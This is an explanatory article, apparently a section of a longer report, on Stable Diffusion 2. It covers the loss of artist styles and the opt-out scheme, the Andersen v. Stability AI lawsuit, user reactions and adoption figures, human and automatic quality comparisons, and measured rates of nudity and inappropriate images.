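### What happened when OpenAI's encoder came back?

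Later models ought to provide a better test. Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, uses both OpenAI's CLIP text encoder and a larger OpenCLIP one. It joins their outputs into one vector for each word fragment, with 768 numbers from the first encoder and 1,280 from the second. Stable Diffusion 3 kept both and added T5, a language model that Google had trained on text alone. If the loss of OpenAI's encoder had been the problem, artists' names should have worked better again in both models.

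But other things changed along with the encoder. The U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL has about three times as many parameters as version 2's, Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net, and Stability AI trained both models on unpublished data. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in named styles. The company's papers on the two models don't report testing artists' names, and the method of Verma and colleagues wouldn't work without the captions. The return of OpenAI's encoder suggests that Stability AI's engineers thought it contributed something OpenCLIP lacked, but doesn't indicate whether that had to do with artists.

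To isolate the encoder's effect, one could train the same U-Net twice on the same captioned pictures, once with each encoder, and compare how well the two models imitate a long list of artists. If the $10 million estimate assumes that each new model halves the range of possible thresholds, it covers about 17 training runs at roughly $600,000 each, so this experiment would cost about $1.2 million. Without it, the encoder remains the most likely main cause, because the change of encoder fits both the timing and the way these models work. The filter probably also made imitation worse for some artists.

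### What did artists withdraw, and what did that miss?

One of Mostaque's arguments for OpenCLIP was that people could see what it had been trained on. Nobody could ask OpenAI to remove a picture from a dataset it had not published. Because LAION's list of links was public, he said, Stability AI could in future offer artists a way to opt out.

Spawning, a company co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, built a website called Have I Been Trained?, where people could search LAION-5B for their own pictures and mark them for exclusion. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to respect these requests when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. In March 2023, Spawning reported that more than 80 million images had been withdrawn. If all of them came from LAION-5B, that would be about 1.4% of the dataset. These were the first removals that Stability AI had promised to make because of who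 owned the pictures, and they came too late for Stable Diffusion 2.

An opt-out applies only to a particular file or website, but popular pictures exist in many copies. Suppose LAION contains 1,000 pictures captioned with a painter's name, 600 on the painter's own website and 400 on fan blogs, in online shops and on pinboards. If the painter withdraws the website, the other 400 stay in the data, which would be more than enough for the model to imitate the style at the threshold measured for version 2.1. Stable Diffusion 3 may have a different threshold, but any artist with a large following is likely to have many copies left in the data after opting out.

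Other people's imitations cause a similar problem. Fans and students make pictures in a famous artist's style and often put the artist's name in the caption. Since 2022, users of image generators have done this on a much larger scale. The artist doesn't own these pictures and may have no right to withdraw them, yet a model can learn the link between name and style from them almost as well as from the originals.

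The text encoders are even harder to deal with. Stable Diffusion 3 included a CLIP model that OpenAI had finished training before Spawning's register existed, so withdrawing a picture from Stability AI's data could not change the vector that CLIP had already learned for the artist's name. If works by related artists and in the same genre remained in the data, the name could still steer the model towards similar images. An opt-out also does not affect the copies of versions 1 and 2 that people had already downloaded, or the small add-on files that users made to teach the models particular styles again.

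### Where does the artists' lawsuit stand?

The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, about two months after the release of version 2.0, and later added Runway. Two of their complaints were that Stability AI had copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion, and that the companies let people use the artists' names to generate images "in the style of" their work. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the second complaint fell under California's right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness. A model in which artists' names hardly work would weaken the second complaint but not the first, because Stability AI had still trained on the pictures.

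In his first ruling, in 2023, Judge William Orrick let Andersen's claim about training go ahead without requiring her to identify every copied picture at that stage. He accepted that the results of a search for her name on Have I Been Trained? made the copying plausible, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023).

In August 2024 he also let the artists pursue their claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works. He held that it did not matter at that stage that the model might store them only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" (order quoted in Loeb & Loeb, 2024). He let them argue that Stability AI had encouraged infringement by the model's users, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI copyright cases, noted that the defendants had not asked the court to dismiss the claims about training copies at that point.

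The artists have not proved their claims. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Verma and colleagues hope that their threshold will help courts establish the facts, since a model is unlikely to imitate an artist with only a few dozen pictures in its training data. But they measured style, and American copyright protects particular works. A model can imitate Andersen's style convincingly without reproducing any of her drawings.

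The right-of-publicity claim is no longer part of the case. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the remaining claims are copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney alone under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsement. The Lanham Act claims still concern the use of artists' names, because the artists accuse Midjourney of falsely implying their endorsement by publishing a list that included their names.

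A ruling on whether Stability AI was allowed to train on the artists' pictures is unlikely before the autumn of 2027. Orrick had planned to hear arguments in November 2026 on whether he could decide the case without a trial, then moved the hearing to February 2027 at the artists' request, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. On 28 September 2026 he postponed it again, to 29 September 2027, over Stability AI's opposition. At that hearing he will also consider whether the artists can represent a larger class. He wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays, but he has not set a trial date.

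## How did users react, and did they adopt the new versions?

Although artists objected to how much Stable Diffusion had learned from their work, many users complained that version 2.0 had lost too many abilities. One wrote on Reddit, "They have nerfed the model," using gamers' slang for weakening something (Creative Bloq, 2022). The Algorithmic Bridge called "a step back" and "a regression" the softest comments on the model's main Reddit forum.

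### What did users object to?

Some users thought Stability AI should not have excluded anything. One told the company that the choice to make NSFW content "should be in the hands of the end user". Another asked on Discord, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" (Whiddington, 2022, *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work*). A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community devoted to unrestricted image models, told critics of the filter, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything" (quoted in The Decoder).

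A more accurate classifier would not have satisfied these people, because they objected to removing pornography as well as to removing beach portraits by mistake. But the comparison with a brush is weak because a model, unlike a brush, can draw only on the images it was trained on, and every developer has to choose those images. CompVis had selected the images for version 1 by size and predicted beauty, so that version was not a snapshot of the internet either. Mostaque replied that Stable Diffusion was like a pizza base, which people could top as they liked.

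A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that the filter would help closed companies win the market. A closed service such as Midjourney can train on sexual images and then block prompts that ask for them, but an open developer has to filter the training data, which the reader expected to make the pictures worse than blocking prompts would.

Other users accepted that a filter might be reasonable but thought this one was crude. One complained on Twitter that it "got triggered by every other classical painting". Another, also quoted by Creative Bloq, said that most of the high-quality images were gone and that a model "can't create something it has never seen before". The claim about the images is a guess, and the claim about what a model can create is too strong, because the U-Net can combine things it learned separately.

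The loss of artists' styles caused the most anger, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, which conceded that version 2 was "objectively much more limited" at making art. But it also argued that the complaints supported the artists, because if the model was worthless without "in the style of", then they had been right that their work was responsible for much of what made its pictures good.

Version 2.0 lost less than many of the complaints implied. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2022), asked it for a "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali" and got an image he recognized as being in Dalí's style. He also got usable pictures of Taylor Swift as president. The Dalí result fits the evidence that version 2 kept the styles of artists with many labelled pictures, and contradicts the claim that every artist's name had stopped working.

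The press paid less attention to complaints about pictures of people than to nudity and Greg Rutkowski. These complaints appear mainly in Stability AI's announcement of version 2.1, where the company said it "listened to our users and adjusted the filters" after people found it harder to generate human figures. This complaint concerns the filter's mistakes most directly, and it is the only one the company answered by loosening the filter.

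Finally, Woolf noted that within 24 hours of the release, users on Reddit and Twitter were reporting worse results from version 2.0 than from 1.5 with the same prompts and settings. He blamed the new text encoder rather than the filter, though he had no test that could separate their effects. This comparison also favours the old model, because people had spent three months learning which words worked with it.

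### Did new ways of prompting help?

Stability AI said that people started getting "fantastic results" within days as they learned to prompt differently. The most important new habit was the negative prompt, a list of things the user does not want to see. A negative prompt $n$ fills the gap in the noise estimate that Stable Diffusion otherwise makes without a prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(n))+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(n))\big]$$

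Here $y$ is the ordinary prompt and $s$ is the usual multiplier. If $n$ is "trees, green", each step moves the picture towards the forest that the user asked for and away from trees and greenery. (Woolf tried this, and got a more surreal forest.)

He then tested seven subjects, including a hamburger, an armchair shaped like an avocado and the head of Steve Jobs. For each, he made nine pictures from the same starting noise, combining three kinds of addition to the prompt (none, a phrase, and a specially trained token) with the same three kinds of negative prompt. Adding phrases such as "8K resolution", a standard trick with version 1, ruined the armchair and removed Dalí's style. Negative prompts such as "ugly, boring, bad anatomy" mostly made the pictures clearer and more detailed, but they removed the human teeth that a cartoon hedgehog was supposed to have.

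So version 2.0 could do better than its first users thought. But Woolf judged the pictures himself and didn't run version 1.5 with the same negative prompts, so his test doesn't show whether the new model had caught up with the old one. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, Willison wrote that negative prompting worked "incredibly well", but he was recommending Woolf's article, so his praise is weak independent confirmation.

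### Who welcomed the changes?

Meyer called the improvement in picture quality entirely good, and Mezha.Media reported that many users praised new functions such as generating an image from the depth of another. Woolf thought it was good for the industry that people would have to stop using living artists as a crutch. The Algorithmic Bridge agreed, but found only one Reddit comment that took the artists' side, in which a user asked readers to imagine losing their jobs to someone who had copied their work with a tool like this.

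Some users defended the release because they expected its restrictions not to last. One Reddit user quoted by Whiddington called the release "the best of both worlds", since Stability AI would have fewer legal problems and the community could add back whatever it wanted. Another person told users not to "freak out", because they would soon be able to generate their favourite celebrities naked.

All of this evidence comes from people who cared enough to post. Users who were happy with version 2.0, or who were happy with 1.5 and ignored the release, had little reason to write about it.

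### How many people used each version?

Hugging Face shows how many times each model was downloaded over roughly the past month. The counts below come from dated copies of its pages: *Text-to-Image History* for May 2024, a user's collection called *Stable Diffusion* for mid-2024, two copies of *SD v1.5* for April and November 2025, and *Image Generation* for 2026. A dash means the page gives no count. XL is Stable Diffusion XL.

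| Date of count | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | 1.27 million | 3.79 million | – | – |
| about June or July 2024 | – | 4.35 million | 780,000 | 6.78 million |
| 28 April 2025 | – | 3.77 million | – | – |
| 4 November 2025 | – | 2.36 million | – | – |
| 11 March 2026 | 396,000 | 1.51 million | – | 1.78 million |

In mid-2024, version 1.5 had about 5.6 times as many downloads as version 2.1, its intended replacement. Version 1.4, the model from the original launch, had probably also been ahead of 2.1 a month or two earlier. Version 2.1 still had 780,000 downloads a month, which is a lot for a model that was supposedly a failure.

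There seems to be no public download count for version 2.0, and these figures begin a year and a half after its release, so they can't show how many people tried version 2 in December 2022 and went back to an earlier version. Likes on Hugging Face accumulate over time, so they also reflect that earlier period. In July 2024, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had 11,100 likes, about three times the 3,790 on Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page. This gap is smaller than the gap in downloads, so version 2.1 may have been more popular early on than it was later, but a like is a very weak sign of use.

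Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. A server that fetches the model every day adds far more to the count than an artist who downloads it once and uses it for two years. A post by dn6, a Hugging Face user, explains that some software fetched files from the version 1.5 page just to find the right settings for a model adapted from it. The count for 1.5 therefore partly reflects the popularity of models adapted from it.

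Adapted models were based on version 1 much more often than on version 2. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that version 1.5 was the most common base for LoRA add-ons on Civitai, a site where people share adapted models and the pictures they make with them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" by base model, and found more than 179,345 for version 1, more than 300,000 for XL, and 128 for version 2.

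Version 1 had about 1,400 results for every one for version 2. If the results had followed the download counts of mid-2024, version 2 would have had around 32,000. People who wanted sexual images seem to have avoided version 2 more than its general unpopularity can explain. But this comparison needs a count of all adapted models by version, including those for landscapes and cartoon characters. If hobbyists made almost nothing of any kind with version 2, its 128 results would be weak evidence of the filter's effect. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also cautions that other differences between the versions could have contributed.

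*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the largest study of deepfake models, doesn't settle whether users adopted the new versions, because it treats Stable Diffusion as one family. The researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. They also reported that version 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, and that 1.5 and XL were the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion.

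Hawkins and colleagues also read the names of 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. Only 3.7% advertised sexual content, although such variants accounted for 9.3% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers suspect that people disguise their models' purpose to stay within the sites' rules. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the share of images on Civitai rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai's users are not typical of everyone who runs Stable Diffusion, but the ability to make sexual images clearly mattered to a large group of them.

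### Why could users keep version 1.5?

Users did not have to upgrade. Version 1.5 came out about a month before 2.0, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. New users could also get it, because the official page belonged to Runway rather than Stability AI. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI had asked for that page to be removed, calling the model a leak of its intellectual property, but then withdrew the request.

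Runway deleted the model's page on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researchers whose 2023 audit found child abuse links in LAION-5B had called the model the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why people could still download it. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models that it had not actively maintained.

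The deletion broke some software but hardly reduced access. An unofficial copy was on Hugging Face within about nine days, and when a user called aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked how to get the model, the user was told to use the copy. In April 2025 the copy had 3.77 million downloads in a month, close to the official page's figure a year earlier.

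Stability AI's page for version 2.1 was still up in September 2025. It later disappeared along with the page for 2.0, so people who want the filtered models now also depend on unofficial copies.

### What else kept people on version 1?

Hardware requirements were probably a minor reason that users stayed with version 1.5 instead of adopting version 2. Version 2.1's U-Net has 865 million parameters and version 1.5's has 860 million, according to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024). Version 2's text encoder was larger, and 768-by-768-pixel images take more memory than 512-by-512 ones, but Stability AI also released a version 2 model for the smaller size. Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net is about three times as large, but by mid-2024 XL had more downloads than 1.5.

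Add-ons were a bigger obstacle, because those made for version 1 didn't work with version 2. Version 1's encoder represents each word fragment with 768 numbers, and version 2's uses 1,024. A LoRA file stores corrections to the model's weight matrices. In the layers that read the prompt, a version 1 file corrects matrices that accept 768 numbers, so it doesn't fit version 2. Where the shapes match, the corrections still don't work, because Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch and its weights mean something different. Textual inversion, which teaches the model a new word by storing a vector for it, has the same problem, so Woolf had to retrain his.

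A shortage of add-ons could keep people on an old model even when they liked the pictures from a new one. *MANTA* (2024), a project that pairs image models with add-ons, tried switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL and found too few add-ons to choose from. XL's pictures were better, but the improvement over 1.5 with its "more robust ecosystem" was minimal.

However, most of that ecosystem didn't exist when version 2.0 came out. Civitai launched the same month, and its users then chose to build their library on version 1. As the library grew, users had more reason to stay with version 1, which in turn gave people more reason to make add-ons for it. A fairly small initial preference could have grown into a very large gap this way. The counts from 2024 and later therefore probably exaggerate how much people disliked version 2, and they can't show how much of the initial preference came from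 the filter, the lost styles or the broken prompts.

Version 1.5's lead could be overcome. By the time XL arrived, the library of add-ons for version 1.5 had grown much larger. XL couldn't use them either, and it needed better hardware, but people still adopted it. Version 2 evidently didn't offer enough to make the same trouble worthwhile.

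## Did Stable Diffusion 2 make worse pictures than version 1?

Users may have stayed with version 1 for its add-ons, so its popularity is poor evidence that it made better pictures. Studies in which people compared pictures side by side are better evidence, and they don't show a general decline. In one, version 2.1 clearly beat version 1.4, and in another it narrowly lost to version 1.5. Neither study included version 2.0, the release that users complained about most, and neither reported separate results for pictures of people.

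### Which version did people prefer?

The better result for version 2 comes from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had trained a network to predict which pictures people like, and they compared six image generators by hand to check the network's scores. Each generator made ten pictures for each of 100 prompts from real users. The researchers picked the best of each ten, ranked the six picks for each prompt, and counted a win whenever one generator's picture ranked above another's. The 512-pixel model of version 2.1 had 463 wins and version 1.4 had 362.

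The researchers did the judging themselves and had no obvious reason to favour either version. But the prompts probably gave version 1 an advantage. Xu and colleagues trained their network on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of what people typed into Stable Diffusion before version 2 existed, and the 100 test prompts seem to be of the same kind.

But choosing the best of ten pictures hides how often a model fails. A model that ruined 70% of its portraits would still have a 97% chance of producing at least one good one in ten attempts. Someone who makes one or two pictures at a time would have a much worse experience than this ranking suggests.

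Version 2.1 did slightly worse than version 1.5 in a study by Stability AI's own researchers. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, asked users to pick their favourite picture from four models:

| Model | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, with a second model that refines details | 48.44% |
| Stable Diffusion XL alone | 36.93% |
| Version 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Version 2.1 | 6.71% |

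Version 1.5 received 54% of the votes that went to either older model. Podell and colleagues don't state who the users were, which prompts they saw or how many votes they cast. If the votes were independent, the study would have needed about 3,900 for a gap this small to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The format also didn't record which older model people preferred when they chose a picture from Stable Diffusion XL.

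The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since version 1.5 was a stronger baseline than 1.4. *A Deep Dive Into Stable Diffusion and Other Leading Text-to-Image Models* reports that both continued from the same checkpoint, but 1.5 trained for 595,000 further steps and 1.4 for 225,000.

Openjourney, a version 1 model fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, came first in Xu and colleagues' ranking, with 507 wins. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, also found that Openjourney excelled in aesthetics. They tested 26 models, partly by having crowdworkers rate pictures from 1 to 5 for qualities such as beauty, realism and fit to the prompt, and found that no model was best at everything. For users who cared mostly about attractive pictures, the real alternative to version 2.1 was an adapted version 1, which may well have been better than either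 base model.

### What did the automatic scores show?

Stability AI compared the versions using FID and CLIPScore. According to its model card, the company generated 512-by-512-pixel pictures from 10,000 random COCO captions, with 50 steps per picture, at each of eight guidance multipliers from 1.5 to 8, and plotted the results as curves.

The curves are more useful than a single pair of scores, which could make one model look better merely because the multiplier suited it. A higher multiplier usually makes pictures fit their prompts better, but it also makes them less varied, which eventually worsens FID.

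Stability AI presents the curves as evidence of "the relative improvements of the checkpoints" on the front page of its code repository, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022). It plotted them without a table of values and noted that the evaluation was not optimized for FID.

The company's own researchers later undermined this kind of evidence. When Podell and colleagues drew similar curves from 10,000 COCO examples, Stable Diffusion XL had a worse FID than both 1.5 and 2.1, although its two forms had together won 85% of the votes in the user study. They concluded that people should judge such models instead. They also cited Kirstain and colleagues, who developed a preference measure called PickScore and had found that models with better FID on COCO tended to make less attractive pictures.

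Xu and colleagues' results show the same problem for versions 1.4 and 2.1:

| Measure | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1, 512 pixels | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the human ranking | 362 | 463 | 2.1 |
| ImageReward, users' prompts | 0.134 | 0.246 | 2.1 |
| ImageReward, COCO captions | −0.086 | 0.155 | 2.1 |
| CLIPScore, users' prompts | 0.276 | 0.268 | 1.4 |
| FID, COCO captions (lower is better) | 17.9 | 18.8 | 1.4 |

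Version 1.4 had the highest CLIPScore of the six generators, ahead of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This may be partly because version 1.4's text encoder comes from CLIP. Podell and colleagues calculated their scores with an OpenCLIP network, which could favour version 2 for the same reason.

Across the six generators, FID had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.09). Six generators are too few for a reliable correlation, but Lee and colleagues also found that automatic scores generally matched people's ratings poorly, especially for realism and beauty.

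ImageReward fits the human ranking better, but Xu and colleagues designed it to predict such rankings, so it doesn't independently confirm this one. Version 2.1's lead in ImageReward score was about 0.24 on COCO's plain captions but only 0.11 on users' prompts, which would make sense if users' prompts relied on artists' names and other phrases that worked better with version 1.

### How can FID improve while portraits get worse?

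Most COCO pictures don't clearly show people. *HyperHuman* (2023), a paper on generating realistic people, used automatic detectors to select pictures with clearly visible humans from COCO's validation set and found 8,236 out of 40,504, about 20%. FID compares averages over the whole set, so a moderate improvement in the other 80% can outweigh a large decline in pictures of people.

For example, suppose that FID used a single number for each picture instead of a long vector, and that real pictures had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with or without people in them. The old model's pictures have a mean of 1 in both groups. The new model's pictures have a mean of 0.5 without people and 2 with people. The variance within each group is still 1 for both models.

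| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without people | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average error with people | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average error overall | 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8 |
| FID for pictures of people | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| FID for the whole set | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The FID for people has quadrupled, yet the overall FID has fallen by a third. (The overall figure is 0.8², or 0.64, plus about 0.03 because the two groups now differ from each other and the variance is therefore too high.)

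FID can also miss bad portraits in a set that contains only portraits. Its image-recognition network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures labelled mainly with kinds of objects and animals. The network can recognize a tennis racket without detecting that the player has six fingers, so a malformed hand may barely change the vector. Small faces make this worse. Xu and colleagues measured FID at 256 by 256 pixels, where a face that fills a tenth of the picture's width is only 26 pixels wide.

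COCO's captions also describe ordinary scenes, such as people eating or skiing. A model could draw these scenes well and still fail at the close-up portraits and elaborate costumes that many users wanted.

### Did pictures of people get worse?

*HyperHuman* tested the versions on its 8,236 pictures of people. Every model made pictures at 512 by 512 pixels from the same captions, with 50 steps and a guidance multiplier of 7.5:

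| Measure | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 24.26 | 22.98 | 24.63 |
| KID × 1,000 (lower is better) | 8.69 | 9.45 | 9.52 |
| FID with CLIP's vectors (lower is better) | 12.93 | 11.41 | 15.01 |
| CLIPScore (higher is better) | 31.72 | 32.13 | 32.11 |

KID compares the same kind of vectors as FID, but doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve.

Contrary to the usual account, version 2.0 beat version 1.5 on three of the four measures, despite losing so many pictures of people from its training data. Version 2.1, which was meant to fix the problem, did worse than 2.0 on all four, though only slightly on two.

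These results don't show that version 2.0 drew people better. FID has the weaknesses described above, and a fixed multiplier may suit some models better than others. Also, "SD 2.1" could mean either the 512-pixel or the 768-pixel model. If *HyperHuman* used the larger one, the model was running below its normal resolution, which could explain its poor scores. At most, the results suggest that version 2.0 could still draw ordinary, clothed people in everyday scenes about as well as 1.5. Stability AI's admission that users had to work harder to get similar pictures of people is better evidence of what those users experienced.

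Nobody seems to have published a count of how often each version gets faces and hands wrong. Stability AI claimed that version 2.1 had "improved anatomy and hands", but illustrated its announcement with selected pictures and gave no measurements. Version 1 also produced bad hands, so a count would need to include it as a baseline. Stable Diffusion XL still got hands wrong, and Podell and colleagues suggest that hands are difficult because they look so different from one photograph to the next, which makes their three-dimensional shape hard to learn.

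Versions 1.5 and 2.1 both sometimes cut off the top of a subject's head in portraits, a fault that had nothing to do with the filter either. Podell and colleagues blame random cropping, which trims training pictures to the same shape and can lead the model to produce cropped subjects.

Stability AI's claim that version 2.0 was better at architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes is no better supported. A good test would have people compare pictures from 1.5 and 2.0 using a set of prompts for each subject. Lee and colleagues used suitable prompts, with categories for people, animals, and indoor and outdoor scenes, but they chose them mainly to test whether a picture matches its description. A picture can match the description "a woman playing the violin" and still have a badly drawn hand.

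### What else changed between the versions?

Even a perfect comparison of versions 1.5 and 2.0 would measure the combined effect of many changes:

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sexual images | none listed | threshold of 0.1 |
| Minimum aesthetic score | 5 in the later stages | 4.5 |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Autoencoder | original | improved decoder |
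| Picture size | 512 pixels | 512 or 768 pixels |
| What the U-Net predicts | noise | noise at 512 pixels, a mixture of noise and picture at 768 |
| Total training steps | 1.54 million | 1.40 million at 512 pixels, 1.69 million at 768 |
| Steps on pictures of 512 pixels or more | 1.30 million | 0.85 million at 512 pixels, 1.14 million at 768 |

The last two rows show that the 512-pixel version of 2.0 trained for 9% fewer steps than version 1.5 in total, but 35% fewer at full resolution. At 256 pixels, a face in the background is only a few blurry pixels, so the U-Net has to learn most of the face's detail in the later, full-resolution stage. Shortening that stage could have made faces worse even without a filter.

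Other changes could have made pictures better. Stability AI said the new text encoder greatly improved quality. The autoencoder's decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels, had received extra training. Podell and colleagues found that it reproduced COCO photographs more accurately than version 1's, with an FID of 4.7 for the reconstructions instead of 5.0. A better decoder would improve fine detail in every picture, including faces, regardless of what the U-Net had learned about people.

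The 768-pixel model also learned to predict a different target. Instead of only the noise ε added to a latent x, it estimated

$$v_t=\alpha_t\,\epsilon-\sigma_t\,x$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the weights of the picture and the noise in the latent at that step. When there is little noise, the target is mostly the noise, and when there is almost only noise, it is mostly the picture. The repository's front page notes that these models tolerate higher guidance multipliers, so running both versions with the same settings isn't necessarily a fair test.

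These changes could affect quality in different directions, so even if the two versions tied, the filter might have damaged pictures of people while the new encoder and decoder improved them by about as much. If version 2.0 were clearly worse, something other than the filter might be responsible. To measure the filter's effect, a developer would have to train the same model on the same data with and without it.

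### Does version 2.1 show that the filter was to blame?

The change from 2.0 to 2.1 comes closer to isolating the filter's effect. The two versions have the same architecture and text encoder, and Stability AI continued training from the 2.0 weights with a weaker filter. If pictures of people improved in 2.1, an obvious explanation is that the weaker filter let harmless photographs of people back into the training data.

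But Stability AI also changed the amount of training. The 512-pixel model trained for 16% longer and the 768-pixel model for 12% longer, according to the step counts on Hugging Face's model card. Stability AI credited both the training and the filter, without trying to separate their effects.

Separating the effect of the looser filter from that of the extra training would require a copy of version 2.0 trained for the same number of extra steps with the old filter. Stability AI trained the 768-pixel model for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold before loosening the filter for the last 155,000. Comparing 2.0 with the model after those 55,000 steps would give some idea of what extra training did by itself, although they made up only about a quarter of the extra training. Stability AI doesn't seem to have released that intermediate model.

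More training should improve pictures of buildings and forests as well as people, whereas a weaker filter should mostly improve pictures of people. Stability AI said that version 2.1 improved anatomy, hands and art styles, and kept version 2.0's strengths in architecture and scenery. This fits the filter explanation, but it is weak evidence because the company was answering complaints about pictures of people and had good reason to emphasize improvements to them.

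The filter probably made pictures of people worse in version 2.0, since Stability AI reported a dramatic drop in pictures of people in the training data, and a model generally needs examples of what it is supposed to draw. It is unclear how much worse they became. *HyperHuman* has the only measurements of pictures of people from all three versions, and they don't show the improvement in 2.1 that Stability AI advertised.

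## How much sexual content could Stable Diffusion 2 still produce?

The filter didn't stop Stable Diffusion 2 from producing nudity. Version 2.0's test results ranged from two-thirds better than version 1.4's to very slightly worse, mainly because the tests counted different things.

### How did version 2.0 compare with version 1.4?

Schramowski and colleagues tested both versions on I2P, their set of real users' prompts, and on their prompts that combine a nationality with the word "body".

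For I2P, they made ten pictures per prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if the NudeNet classifier detected exposed genitalia or the Q16 classifier detected any of a wide range of other offensive content. For the nationality prompts, they used NudeNet alone. In the table below, version 1.4's scores for the individual non-sexual categories come from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which used the same two classifiers.

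| Prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality and "body" | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| I2P, sexual | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| I2P, hate | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| I2P, harassment | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| I2P, violence | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| I2P, self-harm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| I2P, shocking | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| I2P, illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| I2P, all categories | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Version 2.0 was no safer than version 1.4 on I2P as a whole. Stability AI's filter targeted only the sexual category, which improved by 17%, but four of the other six categories got worse and cancelled out the improvement.

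### Why did the nationality prompts improve so much more?

The drop of two-thirds on the nationality prompts is still much larger than 17%. One reason is that the I2P scores depend partly on Q16, which was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. Hardly any of these showed explicit nudity. Q16 can flag a picture from a sexual prompt because it looks violent or disturbing, and removing pornography from the training data does little to prevent such pictures.

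Q16 probably accounts for most of the flagged pictures even in the sexual category. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) made one picture with version 1.4 for each of I2P's 4,703 prompts, and NudeNet found exposed genitalia only 29 times. Those 29 pictures would make up 35% of the sexual category only if it contained just 83 prompts. It is almost certainly much larger, because Schramowski and colleagues collected it with four search terms, taking up to 250 prompts for each. This comparison assumes both groups ran NudeNet with similar settings.

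The filter may have worked equally well on both sets of prompts. If 9 of the 35 percentage points came from pictures that the classifiers flagged only for nudity, and the filter cut those 9 points by two-thirds, to 3, the score would fall from 0.35 to 0.29, as it did.

False positives hide some of the improvement too. If a share $r$ of the pictures is really inappropriate, and the classifiers wrongly flag a share $f$ of the rest, the measured score is

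$$m=r+(1-r)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive rate $f$ at roughly 9% for version 1.4. If we use that value for both versions, the corrected rate on sexual prompts falls from 28.6% in version 1.4 to 22.0% in version 2, a drop of 23% rather than the 17% before correction. False positives therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two sets of prompts. The corrected rates still include images that Q16 rightly flagged for something other than sex.

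The prompts also differ. A nationality followed by "body" doesn't mention nudity, but version 1 produced it because so many of the training pictures closest to those words were nudes. Without those pictures, the closest matches are more likely to be images such as charts comparing average bodies, which version 1 already produced for some nationalities. I2P's sexual prompts can contain other cues that still lead to nudity after the filter has removed that association, so the filter was probably best at preventing nudity that users didn't intend.

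### Was the filter responsible for the improvement?

Some of the same researchers repeated the I2P test with more models in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023). On the sexual prompts, versions 1.4 and 1.5 scored 0.29, version 2.0 scored 0.23 and version 2.1 scored 0.22. The drop from 1.4 to 2.0 was again 0.06. However, version 1.4's new score equals version 2.0's score in the earlier study, so scores from different studies are not comparable even when the prompts are the same.

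The filter made little difference for the worst prompts. Brack and colleagues estimated that the worst prompt in a set of 25 sexual prompts would produce inappropriate pictures 87% of the time with version 1.4 and 86% with version 2.0.

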